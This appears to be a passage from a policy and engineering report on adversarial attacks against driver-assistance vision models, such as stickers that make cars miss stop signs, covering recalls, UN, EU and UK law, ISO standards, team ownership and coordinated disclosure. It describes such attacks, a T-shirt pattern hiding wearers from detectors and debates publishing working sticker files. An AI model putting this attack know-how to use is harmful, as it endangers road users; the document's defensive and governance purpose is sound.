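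In the *X-Cars* case, thousands of drivers had complained that the rear wheels of a 1980 GM model locked too early when they braked, making the car skid. Any car can skid on a wet road, on worn tyres or under hard braking. NHTSA and GM tested 302 of the cars and 528 from other makers. Starr recounted that no test identified a physical cause or reproduced the skids drivers had described, and that the cars braked as well as their competitors. NHTSA lost because it couldn't show that the car was responsible.

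The complaints were weak evidence, partly because of publicity. After television news showed a film of one of the cars spinning, more reports arrived in two weeks than in the previous three and a half years. A widely shared video of a car running a stop sign with stickers on it could cause a similar surge in reports.

The evidence about stickers is easier to interpret than the evidence about skids. A team can drive the same car past the same sign with and without stickers, then repeat the test with other cars. If the other cars stop despite the stickers, that is a reason to blame the vehicle that didn't. In the tests by Wang and colleagues described earlier, published stickers fooled one of the two production cars that could read stop signs. Those tests checked only the display, so they couldn't support a recall by themselves, but braking tests could use the same design.

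A human driver is another useful comparison. If a person can still read the sign easily, it makes little sense to blame the road. If a vandal has removed the sign or painted it completely white, a car without a map has no better chance than a person, and the road is the better explanation. The speed limit sign with tape on the 3 is in between, since Mobileye suggested that a human might misread it too. *X-Cars* doesn't say how to separate these cases, and no court appears to have applied it to an altered sign.

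The trial judge in *X-Cars* also rejected a recall because he thought any remedy for rear-wheel skids would make front-wheel skids more likely. Sign recognition has a similar trade-off, described earlier, between resisting fake signs and resisting hidden ones. A carmaker could argue that its setting was a reasonable compromise, but it would have trouble if a map or a better-trained model improved resistance to both.

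### Recalls without an attacker

Recent robotaxi recalls suggest that difficult road conditions don't excuse a car's bad response. On 20 April 2026, an empty car belonging to Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, drove into flood water on a road with a 40 mph limit. According to Waymo's defect report, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep and slowed but didn't stop. Four days later, Waymo decided to recall all 3,791 affected vehicles.

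Waymo described the defect as the car's failure to stop for flood water. That failure can't reasonably be blamed on the water, even though flood water is a road condition in the everyday sense. The perception software had worked, so the error came at a later stage. A carmaker could likewise describe a stickered sign as a readable sign that its car failed to obey.

A second Waymo recall is closer to the stop-sign example because the cars failed to recognise signs. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists six times in April when cars in Phoenix drove past signs closing a freeway ramp and entered construction zones. In May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. Waymo said the software may have failed to recognise the construction zone or given too much priority to avoiding other hazards. The recall covered 3,871 vehicles, and Waymo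 estimated that all of them had the defect, as one would expect when every car runs the same software.

Neither report mentions an attacker. If someone had used stickers to hide the closure signs, the cars might have entered the same construction zones and endangered the same workers. The case for a recall would still have been weaker, because Waymo's errors had happened 13 times without anyone trying to cause them. NHTSA would have had to argue that a sticker attack was likely enough to justify a recall.

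These recalls are also weak evidence of what a court would require, since Waymo chose to make them. Waymo owns all the cars and can update them remotely, so it has less reason to fight over whether a flaw is legally a defect. It began installing the construction-zone fix on 16 June and had updated the whole fleet by 29 June, whereas Fiat Chrysler had to send many owners a USB stick.

A recall doesn't prove that the repair worked, either. In November 2026 Waymo issued another recall for cars that entered closed freeway lanes, and one for cars that responded badly to hand signals from police. The two recalls covered all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane events, but California had already barred its cars from freeways (*Waymo recalls self-driving cars over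 closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, The Straits Times). The state could impose this ban without NHTSA proving a defect.

NHTSA is also checking an older Waymo repair. It had opened an earlier investigation after a news report that one car failed to stay stopped for a school bus with its lights flashing. In the recall that followed, Waymo noted that no collisions with people near the buses had occurred, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*. Waymo finished the software update in November 2025. A year later, NHTSA began a new inquiry because most of the known incidents had happened after the update, Engadget reported in *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*.

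### UN rules on security and automated driving

In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA looks for defects mostly after the vehicles are on the road. Countries that apply the UN's vehicle regulations, including those in the European Union, instead require an authority to approve a type of vehicle before manufacturers can sell it.

UN Regulation 155 makes cybersecurity part of that approval. A manufacturer must have a management system for finding, assessing and treating security risks, and has to keep watching for new attacks after the vehicle goes on sale. It must report the results to the approval authority at least once a year, and more often if relevant. If its reports or response are inadequate, the authority can withdraw the manufacturer's certificate. The companion Regulation 156 covers software updates, including protection against altered ones.

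Regulation 155 requires a manufacturer to deal with a credible attack even if nobody has used it or been injured by it. But the regulation defines cybersecurity in terms of threats to electrical or electronic components, and it isn't obvious that a sticker on a road sign threatens a component. The regulation's annex of threats includes manipulating what a sensor measures, and gives the example of a magnet held near a gearbox sensor. A sticker does something similar to a camera from further away. The manufacturer also has to assess relevant risks that the annex doesn't list, so leaving stickers out would be unwise.

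Regulation 155 doesn't cover fog on the same sign because there is no attack. Rules on automated driving cover it instead. Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, deals with the system's safety in traffic. It also requires that cyber-attacks not impair the system, and compliance with Regulation 155 serves as proof.

The newest UN rules extend this approach to automated driving in general. The UN working party on automated vehicles approved a draft in January 2026 and sent it to the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations for a vote in June. The draft requires a safety management system, a safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that the system is safe enough), tests, and monitoring and reporting once vehicles are in use. Its benchmark is a competent and careful human driver. A manufacturer should work from the adopted wording and the date it takes effect, since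 the text can change before adoption.

### EU law

The EU makes Regulation 155 compulsory through its General Safety Regulation, (EU) 2019/2144. A separate law on vehicle approval, Regulation (EU) 2018/858, requires a manufacturer to inform the authorities immediately if a vehicle presents a serious risk. That duty applies whatever causes the risk, including an attack, so a manufacturer can't wait for the yearly security report to disclose a dangerous vulnerability. For fully automated vehicles, Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426 also requires reports on safety-critical events that occur during use.

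Two broader laws, the AI Act and the Cyber Resilience Act, mostly don't apply to cars directly. The AI Act requires high-risk systems to have measures against data poisoning and adversarial examples where appropriate. For vehicles under EU type approval, though, the European Commission only has to take those requirements into account when it writes future vehicle rules. The Cyber Resilience Act requires makers of digital products to give an early warning within 24 hours of learning that someone is actively exploiting a vulnerability, but it excludes vehicles that the General Safety Regulation covers.

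EU liability law is clearer than American recall law on part of the road-conditions question. Under the new Product Liability Directive, (EU) 2024/2853, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, software counts as a product. A third party's contribution to the damage doesn't reduce the manufacturer's liability, and the directive's preamble gives the exploitation of a cybersecurity vulnerability as an example. A carmaker therefore couldn't reduce what it owes an injured cyclist by blaming whoever put up the sticker. The cyclist would still have to show that the car was defective, and the directive's liability rules cover compensation after an injury, not a duty to recall.

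### UK law

In Great Britain, the General Product Safety Regulations 2005 require producers to notify the authorities when they know a product they have supplied is unsafe. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 adds a system for authorising self-driving vehicles and makes a named company responsible for how each one drives. The government has said it aims to implement the Act fully in the second half of 2027, so much of the system is not yet operating in late 2026.

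Under the Act, the government must write safety principles that aim for authorised vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. This standard helps with altered signs, because a careful driver would stop at a stop sign with a few stickers on it, whoever put them there, and a car that drives through falls short. But the standard applies to overall safety, and a vehicle could be worse than people at reading stickered signs and still be safer on average.

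The person who alters the sign may also be committing a crime. In England and Wales, section 22A of the Road Traffic Act 1988 makes it an offence to interfere with traffic signs when the danger would be obvious to a reasonable person. Obvious danger might be hard to prove for a small sticker that no human driver would notice. A conviction also wouldn't make the car's model any less sensitive to stickers.

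## Which team should own a flaw, and how should the two work together?

A carmaker is legally responsible for a dangerous flaw but can decide which team handles it. The safety team's methods come from decades of work on parts that fail, and the security team's methods come from defending computers against intruders. Neither set of methods fits well when stickers on a stop sign cause a car to misread it, because no part has failed and no one has gained access to the car's computers.

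### An altered sign under four standards

The car industry's standards divide the work mostly by cause. ISO 26262 covers only malfunctions. It excludes "nominal performance", or how well a system works when nothing in it is faulty, so it doesn't cover a model that misreads a stickered sign when the car has no fault.

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), or ISO 21448, covers much of what ISO 26262 leaves out. It deals with hazards that arise because engineers specified a function badly or the function doesn't perform well enough, such as when a sign reader fails in fog. But it does not apply to cybersecurity threats, so if the stickers count as one, it leaves them out too.

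ISO/SAE 21434, *Road vehicles — Cybersecurity engineering* (2021), covers cybersecurity risks to a vehicle's electrical and electronic systems, including their components and interfaces. Like UN Regulation 155, it leaves unclear whether it applies to stickers, though a security engineer could argue that the camera is an interface and the sticker is an attack through it.

The newest of the four is ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), or ISO/PAS 8800. It covers the risk from inadequate outputs of AI in a vehicle, and a misread sign fits that description well. But it extends ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 rather than the security standard, and it leaves hazard analysis to other standards. Automotive IQ's *Understanding ISO/PAS 8800 in Vehicle Safety Systems*, a trade article, claims that the specification emphasises "robust cybersecurity measures". That is hard to reconcile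 with the specification's introduction, which lists no security standard among the related publications, or its table of contents, which has no heading that mentions security.

The same misread sign can therefore fall under different standards depending on why the car misread it. The placements in this table are judgments, because none of the published scopes mentions road signs.

| Why the car misses the stop sign | Standard that fits best |
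|---|---|
| A chip in the camera has failed | ISO 26262 |
| The model can't read signs in fog | ISO 21448, with ISO/PAS 8800 for the model |
| Someone put stickers on the sign to fool cars | ISO/SAE 21434 for the attack, ISO/PAS 8800 for the model's weakness |
| A teenager put a band's stickers on the sign without thinking about cars | ISO 21448, with ISO/PAS 8800 for the model |

The stickers in the last two rows could be identical. The rows differ only in what a stranger intended, which the carmaker may never learn. These boundaries may also change, because ISO lists ISO 21448, ISO/PAS 8800 and the safety management part of ISO 26262 for revision.

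The standards require only limited exchange between the teams. ISO 26262 requires a company, as part of its safety culture, to have effective communication channels with related disciplines such as cybersecurity, according to Ward (2019), in *IEC 61508 and cybersecurity*, a message to a mailing list for safety engineers. An annex suggests points where the teams could exchange information, from early planning until after production starts. The annex is only informative, so a company can comply with the standard without following it.

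*Critical Alignment for Security Safety and Product Teams in Automotive Development*, a page by the engineering tools vendor Jama Software, states that ISO/SAE 21434 also requires such channels. The scope of ISO 21448 excludes cybersecurity, and the introduction to ISO/PAS 8800 doesn't mention security staff. Requiring teams to communicate also doesn't settle who decides when they disagree.

### How organisations divide the work

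Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020) interviewed staff at 28 organisations for *Adversarial Machine Learning - Industry Perspectives* and found that few were prepared for attacks on machine learning. Of the 25 organisations that gave a usable answer, 22 lacked the right tools to secure their models. Only six of the 28 were ready to assign staff to the problem. Many security analysts assumed that popular machine learning toolkits were secure against such attacks, and organisations that bought machine learning as a service tended to leave the problem to the provider.

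These figures are too old to describe companies today, and none of the 28 was a carmaker. But the study's design illustrates the gap between the teams. At each organisation, the researchers interviewed a model developer and someone responsible for security, but nobody responsible for safety, and they left out failures that didn't involve an attacker. One machine learning engineer wanted to know the worst possible outcome if someone fooled the system, which at a carmaker is a question for the safety team.

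Other accounts are closer to vehicle engineering. Wang, Graziotin and colleagues (2018), one of whom listed a Bosch address, described communication during safety analysis as "uncultivated" in practice. Formal documents transfer information completely, but requirements change so fast that engineers pass on many of them in unregulated conversations.

*Cyber Security and Safety* (2020) is a code of practice from the Institution of Engineering and Technology, a British professional body, produced with support from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. It warns that safety and security teams often work in different parts of an organisation. In many organisations, only very senior managers are responsible for both, and they may lack the technical knowledge to make the teams work together. Johnson's doctoral thesis, *Assuring Safety and Security* (2020), lists unclear responsibilities and inadequate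 processes for accepting risk among the barriers. A white paper from the British standards body BSI says there is still little practical guidance for day-to-day cooperation.

These accounts mostly agree, but they rely heavily on professional experience and case studies. None of them reports how many flaws get lost between two teams or compares companies that divide the work differently, so the choice of how to assign ownership has to rest mainly on argument.

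### Ownership by cause

The simplest arrangement gives attacks to the security team and everything else to the safety team. The best argument for this split is that the teams have different expertise. Lin and colleagues argue that a clear boundary lets organisations direct money and suitable methods to each kind of risk. IET notes that security engineers consider what a malicious person might do, including steps that look irrational to a safety engineer but prepare for an attack.

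The main weakness is that the cause of an incident is often the last thing to be discovered. Until then, each team can reasonably believe the case belongs to the other. According to IET, organisations have commonly told safety engineers to exclude malicious action from their analysis. If the security team also ignores anything that doesn't involve an intruder, neither team will examine the stickers.

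### Ownership by consequence

A company could instead give the safety team every flaw that could injure someone, whatever the cause. The best argument for this is that a company usually learns that a car behaved dangerously long before it learns why. It also lets one team add up the whole risk. Suppose a carmaker tolerates at most one expected injury a year from missed signs, and dirt and stickers each cause 0.7. Two teams working separately could each find their share acceptable, even though the total of 1.4 is over the limit.

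But IET points out that safety analysis typically treats the likelihood of a cause as fixed unless the system's design or use changes. A safety team that closes a report because the attack is too difficult may therefore not notice when someone publishes the method.

### Joint ownership with one accountable lead

In the third arrangement, both teams work on the case and one named person is accountable for the decisions. IET's code supports something similar. Under the code, the board is accountable for both safety and security, delegation should be traceable, and delegated staff should have a way to escalate disagreements they can't resolve. The best argument for this arrangement is that the company can restrict a dangerous function immediately, before deciding what kind of problem it has.

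Its main weakness is that each team can assume the other is checking, so neither does the work. It also takes up two teams' time. The lead has to come from one of the teams, and IET considers it uncommon for one person to have all the skills needed, so a lead from the safety team may underrate an attack. A lead who lacks the authority to restrict cars can only coordinate the teams' work.

Joint ownership is probably worthwhile only for flaws that could affect how the vehicle moves. The safety team should lead on those flaws because someone could be injured, while security staff should run any search for an intruder. The security team can own a leaked customer database by itself.

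Some engineers would go further and combine the two disciplines' analyses. Piatek (2025), drawing on more than ten years in industry, argues for a unified approach because both disciplines identify risks, look for vulnerabilities and add mitigations. Asplund, McDermid and colleagues (2018), in *Rapid Integration of CPS Security and Safety*, cite the objection that unification could compromise either discipline's techniques, and add the cost of training engineers outside their field. Johnson keeps the disciplines separate but sets "synchronisation points" where they exchange the information each needs.

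Johnson's approach suits machine learning flaws better. The two disciplines follow similar steps but need different knowledge at each one. For example, an engineer who can list everything that might go wrong at a junction won't necessarily know how someone could steal a signing key.

### Tracing attacks to hazards

In a joint analysis, security staff list the ways an attacker could reach the system, safety staff list the hazards, and together they trace which attacks could cause which hazards. SAE J3061, an older guide to vehicle cybersecurity, recommends doing the two analyses at the same time. But it doesn't explain how to integrate them, according to *Collaborative Analysis Framework of Safety and Security for Autonomous Vehicles* (Cui, Sabaliauskaite and colleagues, 2019).

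It helps if the safety team describes each hazard without naming a cause. "The car fails to stop at a junction" allows for any cause, whereas "a camera fault makes the car miss a stop sign" focuses attention on the camera. The IET code recommends this convention, which comes from a hazard analysis method called STPA. It also warns against dropping a risk because nobody can think of a credible cause, since an attacker might create one.

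Cui and colleagues trace the connections with matrices. One matrix, AB, records which failures each attack can trigger. BS records which components each failure affects, and SF records which driving functions use each component. Multiplying them connects attacks to functions:

AF = AB × BS × SF

If the matrices multiplied to produce AF contain only 0s and 1s, each entry in AF counts the routes from one attack to one function. For example, if altered camera data can trigger two failures, and each affects one component that the braking function uses, the entry for braking is 2.

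This is a good way to find connections that people might overlook, but the number of routes is a poor measure of danger. Cui and colleagues rate an entry "high" if it is at least halfway between the smallest and largest entries in the matrix. If the entries run from 0 to 2, an attack with two routes rates high. Adding an attack with five routes drops the first attack to medium, although it is as dangerous as before. One route to the brakes can also be more dangerous than five routes to the wipers.

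### The Cyber Risk Assessment Framework

Asplund and colleagues designed a quicker method, the Cyber Risk Assessment Framework, for checking whether a decision by one team causes trouble for the other. It is based on a table that connects the properties of data that security engineers protect with those that safety engineers rely on. These are some of its entries:

| Security property | Safety properties that its loss may affect |
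|---|---|
| Integrity | Accuracy, completeness, sequencing |
| Availability | Accessibility, priority, timeliness |
| Authentication or authorisation | Accessibility, integrity, lifetime |

In this method, one team writes down the risk it has found, the decision it proposes and the properties of the data that the decision affects. The other team uses the table to check for conflicts. The two teams then resolve or accept any conflict.

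In one example, a ship's crew could switch the engines into a mode that was temporarily more efficient but wore them out over time. Anyone could use the switch, so security engineers proposed a password that would lock people out after repeated mistakes. Safety engineers objected that the crew might need the mode in an emergency, when people mistype passwords. They suggested locking the door to the room instead, so that the crew would deal with access at a calmer moment. A door lock alone would leave no way to establish later who had used the switch, but the security engineers accepted that risk.

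To apply the framework to a car, consider the altered camera data described earlier. The security team classifies the attack as tampering, which destroys the integrity of the images. The table then leads the safety team to three kinds of error:

- **Accuracy:** a pedestrian seems to be walking out of the lane, so the car doesn't brake.
- **Completeness:** the pedestrian is missing from the images altogether.
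- **Sequencing:** the images arrive in the wrong order or come from an old recording, so the car responds to a road that has since changed.

Suppose the security team proposes that the camera sign every image so that the car's computer can reject altered ones. This is a decision about authentication, which the table links to accessibility. The safety team notices that if a key expires or the check runs late, the computer will reject genuine images and the car will lose its camera feed at motorway speed. The teams might agree that the car should then slow down and continue on its other sensors, if tests show that this is safe.

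The framework is less useful for stickers on road signs. The camera records the stickered sign accurately, so the image keeps its integrity and the table has no obvious place to start. Asplund and colleagues acknowledge that their method gets harder to use as the connection to the computing part of a system becomes vaguer. For attacks on the car's surroundings, it is better to start from the hazard and work out what the camera would have to record to cause it.

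They also estimate that the framework could save 20% of costs. In one project, 16% of the requirements concerned security, and 5% of those, or 0.8% of all requirements, had unexpected interactions with safety. Reworking software late can cost up to 25 times as much as the original work, and 25 times 0.8% is 20%. This is closer to an upper limit than a forecast, because it assumes the most expensive rework every time. If rework cost five times as much as the original work, the saving would be 4%.

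### A case of unexplained braking

In this invented case, a carmaker has sold 50,000 cars with a driver-assistance system. On Monday, an owner reports that her car braked hard on a motorway with nothing ahead, and that a lorry nearly hit it. Her dealer finds no fault.

When the first report arrives, the complaints desk opens a single case that both teams can see. Before anyone looks for a cause, the desk asks the dealer not to reset the car, because a reset could destroy evidence of tampering. Data staff save the camera images, radar data, model outputs, software version and update history. They search the fleet's records and find two similar events.

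On Tuesday, both teams meet and a safety engineer becomes the lead, because hard braking on a motorway could kill people in the vehicle behind. She may restrict functions for up to two weeks without anyone's approval.

**Restriction.** The carmaker should restrict a function before it knows the cause if someone could plausibly be killed, the people at risk can't reliably prevent it, and nobody can show that the events have stopped. All three conditions are met here. The lead should choose the smallest restriction that removes the hazard. According to the records, the cruise control applied the brakes, so she limits it to 50 mph on roads where it can't cause a large difference in speed between vehicles, disables it on motorways, and leaves emergency braking on.

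The decision would be harder if the emergency braking itself had caused the events. Suppose it prevents four injuries a month across the fleet, while the false braking would cause one. Switching it off would then do more harm than leaving it on. The lead also needs the security team to tell her quickly whether she can trust the update system, because she is about to use it to change a setting on every car.

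**Investigation.** The teams work in parallel and exchange evidence as they find it.

| Safety gives security | Security gives safety |
|---|---|
| The time and place of each event | Whether the cars share an update, a repair shop or a network connection |
| The exact wrong output, such as a pedestrian 20 metres ahead for 12 frames | Which attacks could produce that output, and what traces they would leave |
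| Other wrong outputs that would cause the same braking | Whether someone could repeat the attack at will, and on how many cars |

Security staff find that the model files match the versions that passed testing, so nobody has replaced them since. The safety team notices that all three events happened at dusk on the same short stretch of road. Engineers visit it and find a new digital billboard showing a life-size runner in a shoe advertisement. When they run the saved images through the perception software, it detects a pedestrian unless they blank out the billboard.

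Anyone who can buy an advertisement could cause the same braking on purpose, at a time and place they choose, so the cars' sensitivity to pictures is a vulnerability as well as an accidental flaw. Under ownership by cause, the security team could close the case because nobody attacked the cars. Instead, it estimates how easily someone could exploit the sensitivity, while the safety team estimates how many roads have such billboards.

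**Repair and retesting.** The machine learning engineers change the system, and then both teams test it. The safety team checks that the car still brakes for real people, because a model that has learned to ignore pictures might ignore some pedestrians too. The security team tries other pictures, screens and projectors. ISO lists clauses in ISO/PAS 8800 for this stage, including evaluation of risk in the field and retraining, revalidation and reapproval of the model.

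**Accepting the remaining risk.** Suppose the repaired car still brakes briefly for one picture in a thousand. A named executive with authority delegated by the board should decide whether that is acceptable, after both teams have given their opinions in writing. Neither the engineers who built the repair nor a manager with a sales target for the car should make this decision. If either team objects, the case goes to the board, which IET regards as the ultimate owner of the risk. No executive can accept a risk that the law requires the company to remove.

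An independent review is worthwhile when the potential harm is this serious. IET considers it inadequate for separate safety and security experts to do these reviews without talking to each other.

To close the case, the lead lifts the restriction and records what would reopen it. These triggers should include another unexplained event, a published attack that uses pictures, and any plan to put the same model in a driverless car. The company should also set a date to review the case even if none of them occurs.

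### Quick patches and full retesting

Security staff are used to fixing a flaw immediately, before attackers can exploit it. Safety staff prefer to consider the fix carefully first, because a rushed change can create a new hazard. IET describes this as a conflict of cultures, but the company can often directly compare fixing the flaw immediately with taking more time.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a flaw causes an average of 0.1 injuries a week and full retesting takes four weeks. Waiting would then lead to 0.4 injuries on average. A patch released tomorrow has a 5% chance of introducing a fault that injures ten people, or 0.5 injuries on average. These averages are too close for such rough estimates to show which option is safer.

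If a temporary restriction prevents 90% of the injuries, the harm from waiting falls to only 0.04, and full retesting is clearly better. The security team should keep watching for attacks in the meantime, because a tenfold rise in the rate of injuries would make the choice close again.

### Secrecy and open reporting

Safety improves when people report problems freely and others learn from them, but security staff often want to keep a flaw secret until the company has fixed it. Lin and colleagues note that transparency can help people debug a system but can also reveal its vulnerabilities. The IET asks for an open, learning culture that keeps "appropriate confidentiality", but doesn't specify what is appropriate.

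A workable rule is to share information about the hazard widely but restrict details of the attack to the people who need them. In the braking case, dealers need to know that cars may brake near bright billboards and how to preserve the data, but they don't need the picture that triggers the braking most reliably. The safety engineers on the case do need it, because they can't assess the hazard without reproducing it.

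Fear of blame can keep a flaw hidden as effectively as secrecy. An engineer who left a debugging port open may not mention it if she could lose her job for admitting it. IET therefore recommends that investigations focus on preventing the next failure rather than finding someone to blame.

### Shutting down and staying available

When security staff find an infected office computer, they usually disconnect it. Doing the same to a car at 65 mph can be dangerous, because the car needs its sensors and brakes until it has stopped somewhere safe. The teams should agree in advance which functions must keep working during an attack, even if the attacker may have interfered with them.

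Aviation has had a similar problem with cockpit doors. After the hijackings of 11 September 2001, airlines fitted reinforced doors that pilots could keep locked from inside. In 2015, a suicidal co-pilot used such a door to lock out the captain of an Airbus A320 and crashed the plane. As IET points out, safety and security both aimed to protect the people on board, but the measure that kept hijackers out also kept the captain out. Some people have suggested unlocking the door from the ground, but others fear that this would give hackers a way in.

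A remote command to stop a fleet of cars involves the same trade-off. It lets the safety team act within minutes, but anyone who steals access to it can stop thousands of cars in traffic. The carmaker can reduce the danger by having the cars pull over gradually and by requiring one person from each team to approve the command. The second approval takes time, so the teams should practise when the second person may be hard to reach, such as at three in the morning on a public holiday.

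## How should a reported flaw be fixed and disclosed?

In the braking case, the carmaker learned of the problem from an owner's complaint. It may also hear about flaws from outside researchers who want to publish them. Security teams usually handle such reports through coordinated disclosure, in which the researcher tells the company privately, the company gets time to prepare a fix, and then one or both publish the details.

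According to CISA's *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), which four other cybersecurity agencies co-wrote, a company should publish a policy that tells researchers what they may test, how to report a vulnerability and when to expect a fix. In the policy, the company should also promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow it in good faith. The company should answer each report promptly, for example within two or three business days. It then assesses the vulnerability, prepares a fix, lets the researcher check it and publishes an advisory.

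CISA advises companies to keep vulnerability reports separate from customer support, where staff may overlook or leak them. This advice needs some adjustment for cars, because a driver whose car brakes for no reason can't know whether the cause is a vulnerability. Complaints staff therefore need a quick way to pass such cases to the team that handles researchers' reports.

### Why machine learning strains the process

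Coordinated disclosure works best when one company owns the faulty code and can fix it by changing a few lines and sending every customer the same patch. A model's sensitivity to stickers is different because there is no faulty line to change, and the usual way of training models produces the same weakness at many companies. Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) proposes a central body that would pass each report to every company affected.

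Fixes are often partial too. Lohn and Hoffman (2022), in *Securing AI*, describe the winner of a competition to make image classifiers resist subtle noise. Its accuracy without an attack fell from 79% to 62%, and the noise still fooled it more than half the time. A carmaker that accepted this trade-off would see everyday errors nearly double. The loss may be smaller for a model that only reads road signs, but the carmaker has to measure it.

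Flaws are also harder to define, because everyone expects a trained model to make some mistakes. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) gives the example of a spam filter. A report that it missed one email is of little use, but a simple method for getting any email past it is valuable. Similarly, a carmaker would learn much more from a report of a sticker that makes its cars miss most stop signs than from a report of one missed sign.

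CERT/CC confronted these problems in March 2020, when it published a vulnerability note about all neural networks that classify inputs and learn by gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a model's weights. CERT/CC wrote that an attacker can slightly change an input that the model labels correctly so that it gets a different label. Finding such a change took between seconds and weeks on ordinary computers.

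CERT/CC knew of no specific practical solution. It notified no vendors because its note wasn't about any particular product. The note's formal definition also fits stickers poorly, because it covers slight changes to the whole picture, and a sticker greatly changes a small part of it. CERT/CC wrote that road stickers could make a Tesla change lanes "arbitrarily", but Tencent Keen Security Lab had shown a lane change at only one junction.

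### Giving an algorithm a CVE number

*On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (Spring, Galyardt and colleagues, 2020), which three of the note's four authors helped write, is a thought experiment about what would change if such a flaw received a CVE number. CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) is a public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. Many organisations use its numbers to find and patch vulnerabilities, so a flaw without one may get no attention. The paper goes through the six services that make up vulnerability management.

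The way flaws are discovered would change little, except that academics who attack models would count as vulnerability researchers. One tracker had already listed more than 1,900 of their papers since 2014.

When a report arrives, analysts have to decide how urgent the flaw is, often with a CVSS score. Under version 3.1, they score the reasonable worst case, which is hard to limit for an algorithm that could be part of almost anything. Spring and colleagues assumed that an attacker could reach the model over a network, without logging in, and cause a car to crash. This gave the maximum score of 10.0, which they thought was probably unreasonable. If the attacker needs physical access and everything else stays the same, the score is 7.3. CERT/CC's note lists a base score of 0 only because its scoring fields are blank.

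During analysis, a company looks for the root cause, develops countermeasures and checks which of its products are affected. For an ordinary vulnerability, it can look up the software version. This check is harder for a machine learning vulnerability because few companies keep a list of which algorithms their products use, and suppliers may refuse to say.

Coordination brings together the people who found a flaw and those who can fix it. Here the finders would be confused, since researchers have known about the flaw for years, and nobody could say which vendors to contact.

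Security researchers usually warn the vendor before they publish a flaw, while machine learning researchers usually publish without warning. Spring and colleagues expected these habits to conflict but didn't predict which group would change its practice.

The last service is response, in which an organisation finds and protects its vulnerable systems. No simple scan can detect this flaw and no complete fix exists, so the number could stay open for years. But the organisation would at least know about the risk, and could add other protections or stop using the system.

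Under the CVE rules of the time, the flaw seemed to qualify for a CVE number. A single number would cover every product using the algorithm, because nobody knew a secure way to use it. But several of CERT/CC's analysts thought the flaw belonged in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), which lists types of mistake rather than individual vulnerabilities. The CWE already had an entry for recognition systems that handle adversarial inputs badly. Spring and colleagues made no final recommendation.

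### Flaws in one trained model

Spring and colleagues then imagined giving the number to a trained model instead. Their example was a T-shirt pattern that hid its wearer from two publicly available pretrained object detectors. A model file has a version and can stay in use for years, which makes it much more like an ordinary product. The advice to operators can also be more specific, such as switching to infrared cameras, which a pattern can fool only if it controls heat as well as colour.

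The disadvantage is that one algorithm can produce many models, which people retrain and copy in ways that are hard to track. Researchers might also stop sharing their models if they thought a CVE number would hurt their reputation. Spring and colleagues still expected at most several hundred new CVE numbers a year, compared with about 20,000 for all vulnerabilities in 2019.

The repair depends on whether the flaw is in the model or the training algorithm. A backdoor is a flaw in one model and the models derived from it, so replacing them with cleanly trained ones removes it. Sensitivity to stickers comes from the training algorithm, so a new model may be sensitive to different stickers.

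For a car, it makes more sense to attach the CVE number to a release of the vehicle's software than to the machine learning model alone. In Wang and colleagues' simulations, the same attack on the same model caused violations or didn't depending on how hard the car braked, so a number for the model alone would flag cars that stop safely. A software release includes the model, the tracker and the braking settings, and CVE numbers already work well for software releases. The record can still name the model, so that other companies that use it know to test their own vehicles.

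### What to put in a report

A carmaker has to reproduce a reported problem. CISA suggests that an ideal report contains a small demonstration, a written explanation and an assessment of the impact. A report about a car also has to describe the road. The table shows what a researcher might send about a hypothetical sticker attack.

| Information | Example |
|---|---|
| Vehicle and software | Car model and year, software release 4.2, date of the test, camera type if known |
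| Flaw | Sticker on a stop sign makes the car miss it |
| Physical conditions | Closed track, dry, overcast, 2 pm, 35 mph, sticker 30 cm wide, sign 2 metres high |
| Result | Crossed the stop line in 12 of 20 runs |
| Comparisons | 0 of 20 runs with a clean sign, 1 of 20 with a plain sticker of the same size |
| Vehicle behaviour | No sign on the display, no braking, no warning to the driver |
| What the attacker needs | A printer and the sticker file, with no access to the car |

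The software release and the date matter because a carmaker can change a model overnight. Cattell and colleagues note that users of online models often can't see which version they have, and that a problem may no longer be reproducible after a fix. If the researcher doesn't know the model's version, the carmaker can usually work it out from the software release.

The comparisons show how much of the effect is due to the attack. In this example, a plain sticker of the same size caused one failure, so covering part of the sign explains very little of the result.

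The number of runs matters as much as the percentage. If an attack works in 9 of 10 runs, the true success rate could plausibly be from about 56% to nearly 100%. With 90 successes in 100 runs, the range narrows to 82–95%. These ranges assume that the runs are independent, which they aren't if the researcher did them all in one afternoon with one sticker. Ten runs on each of several days are more informative than 50 in a row.

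### Should a report include a working attack?

Lohn and Hoffman argue that disclosures should provide working exploits more often. An exploit is the means of carrying out an attack, such as a program or, here, a sticker file. They reason that a defender can't find machine learning flaws by checking version numbers and may have to try the attack to see whether it works. They also consider publishing exploits less risky for machine learning than for ordinary software, because machine learning exploits tend to fail outside the laboratory.

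The need to test is real, because the same stickers can fool one production car and fail on another, as Wang and colleagues found.

An unreliable attack can still hurt people. If a sticker on a stop sign works on one approach in 20, and 100 affected cars pass it before someone takes it down, about five will miss the sign. One of Lohn and Hoffman's examples is a phone that adapts to its owner's face, so an attack on one phone may fail on another. But thousands of cars can run exactly the same model. Attacks also improve, as when Wang and colleagues redesigned the stop-sign stickers.

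Most of the benefit is available without publishing the sticker. The researcher can give the sticker file to the carmaker and to a coordinator such as CERT/CC, who can pass it to other companies that need to test their cars. The public report can describe the test and its results, and the researcher can publish the file once most of the cars have been repaired.

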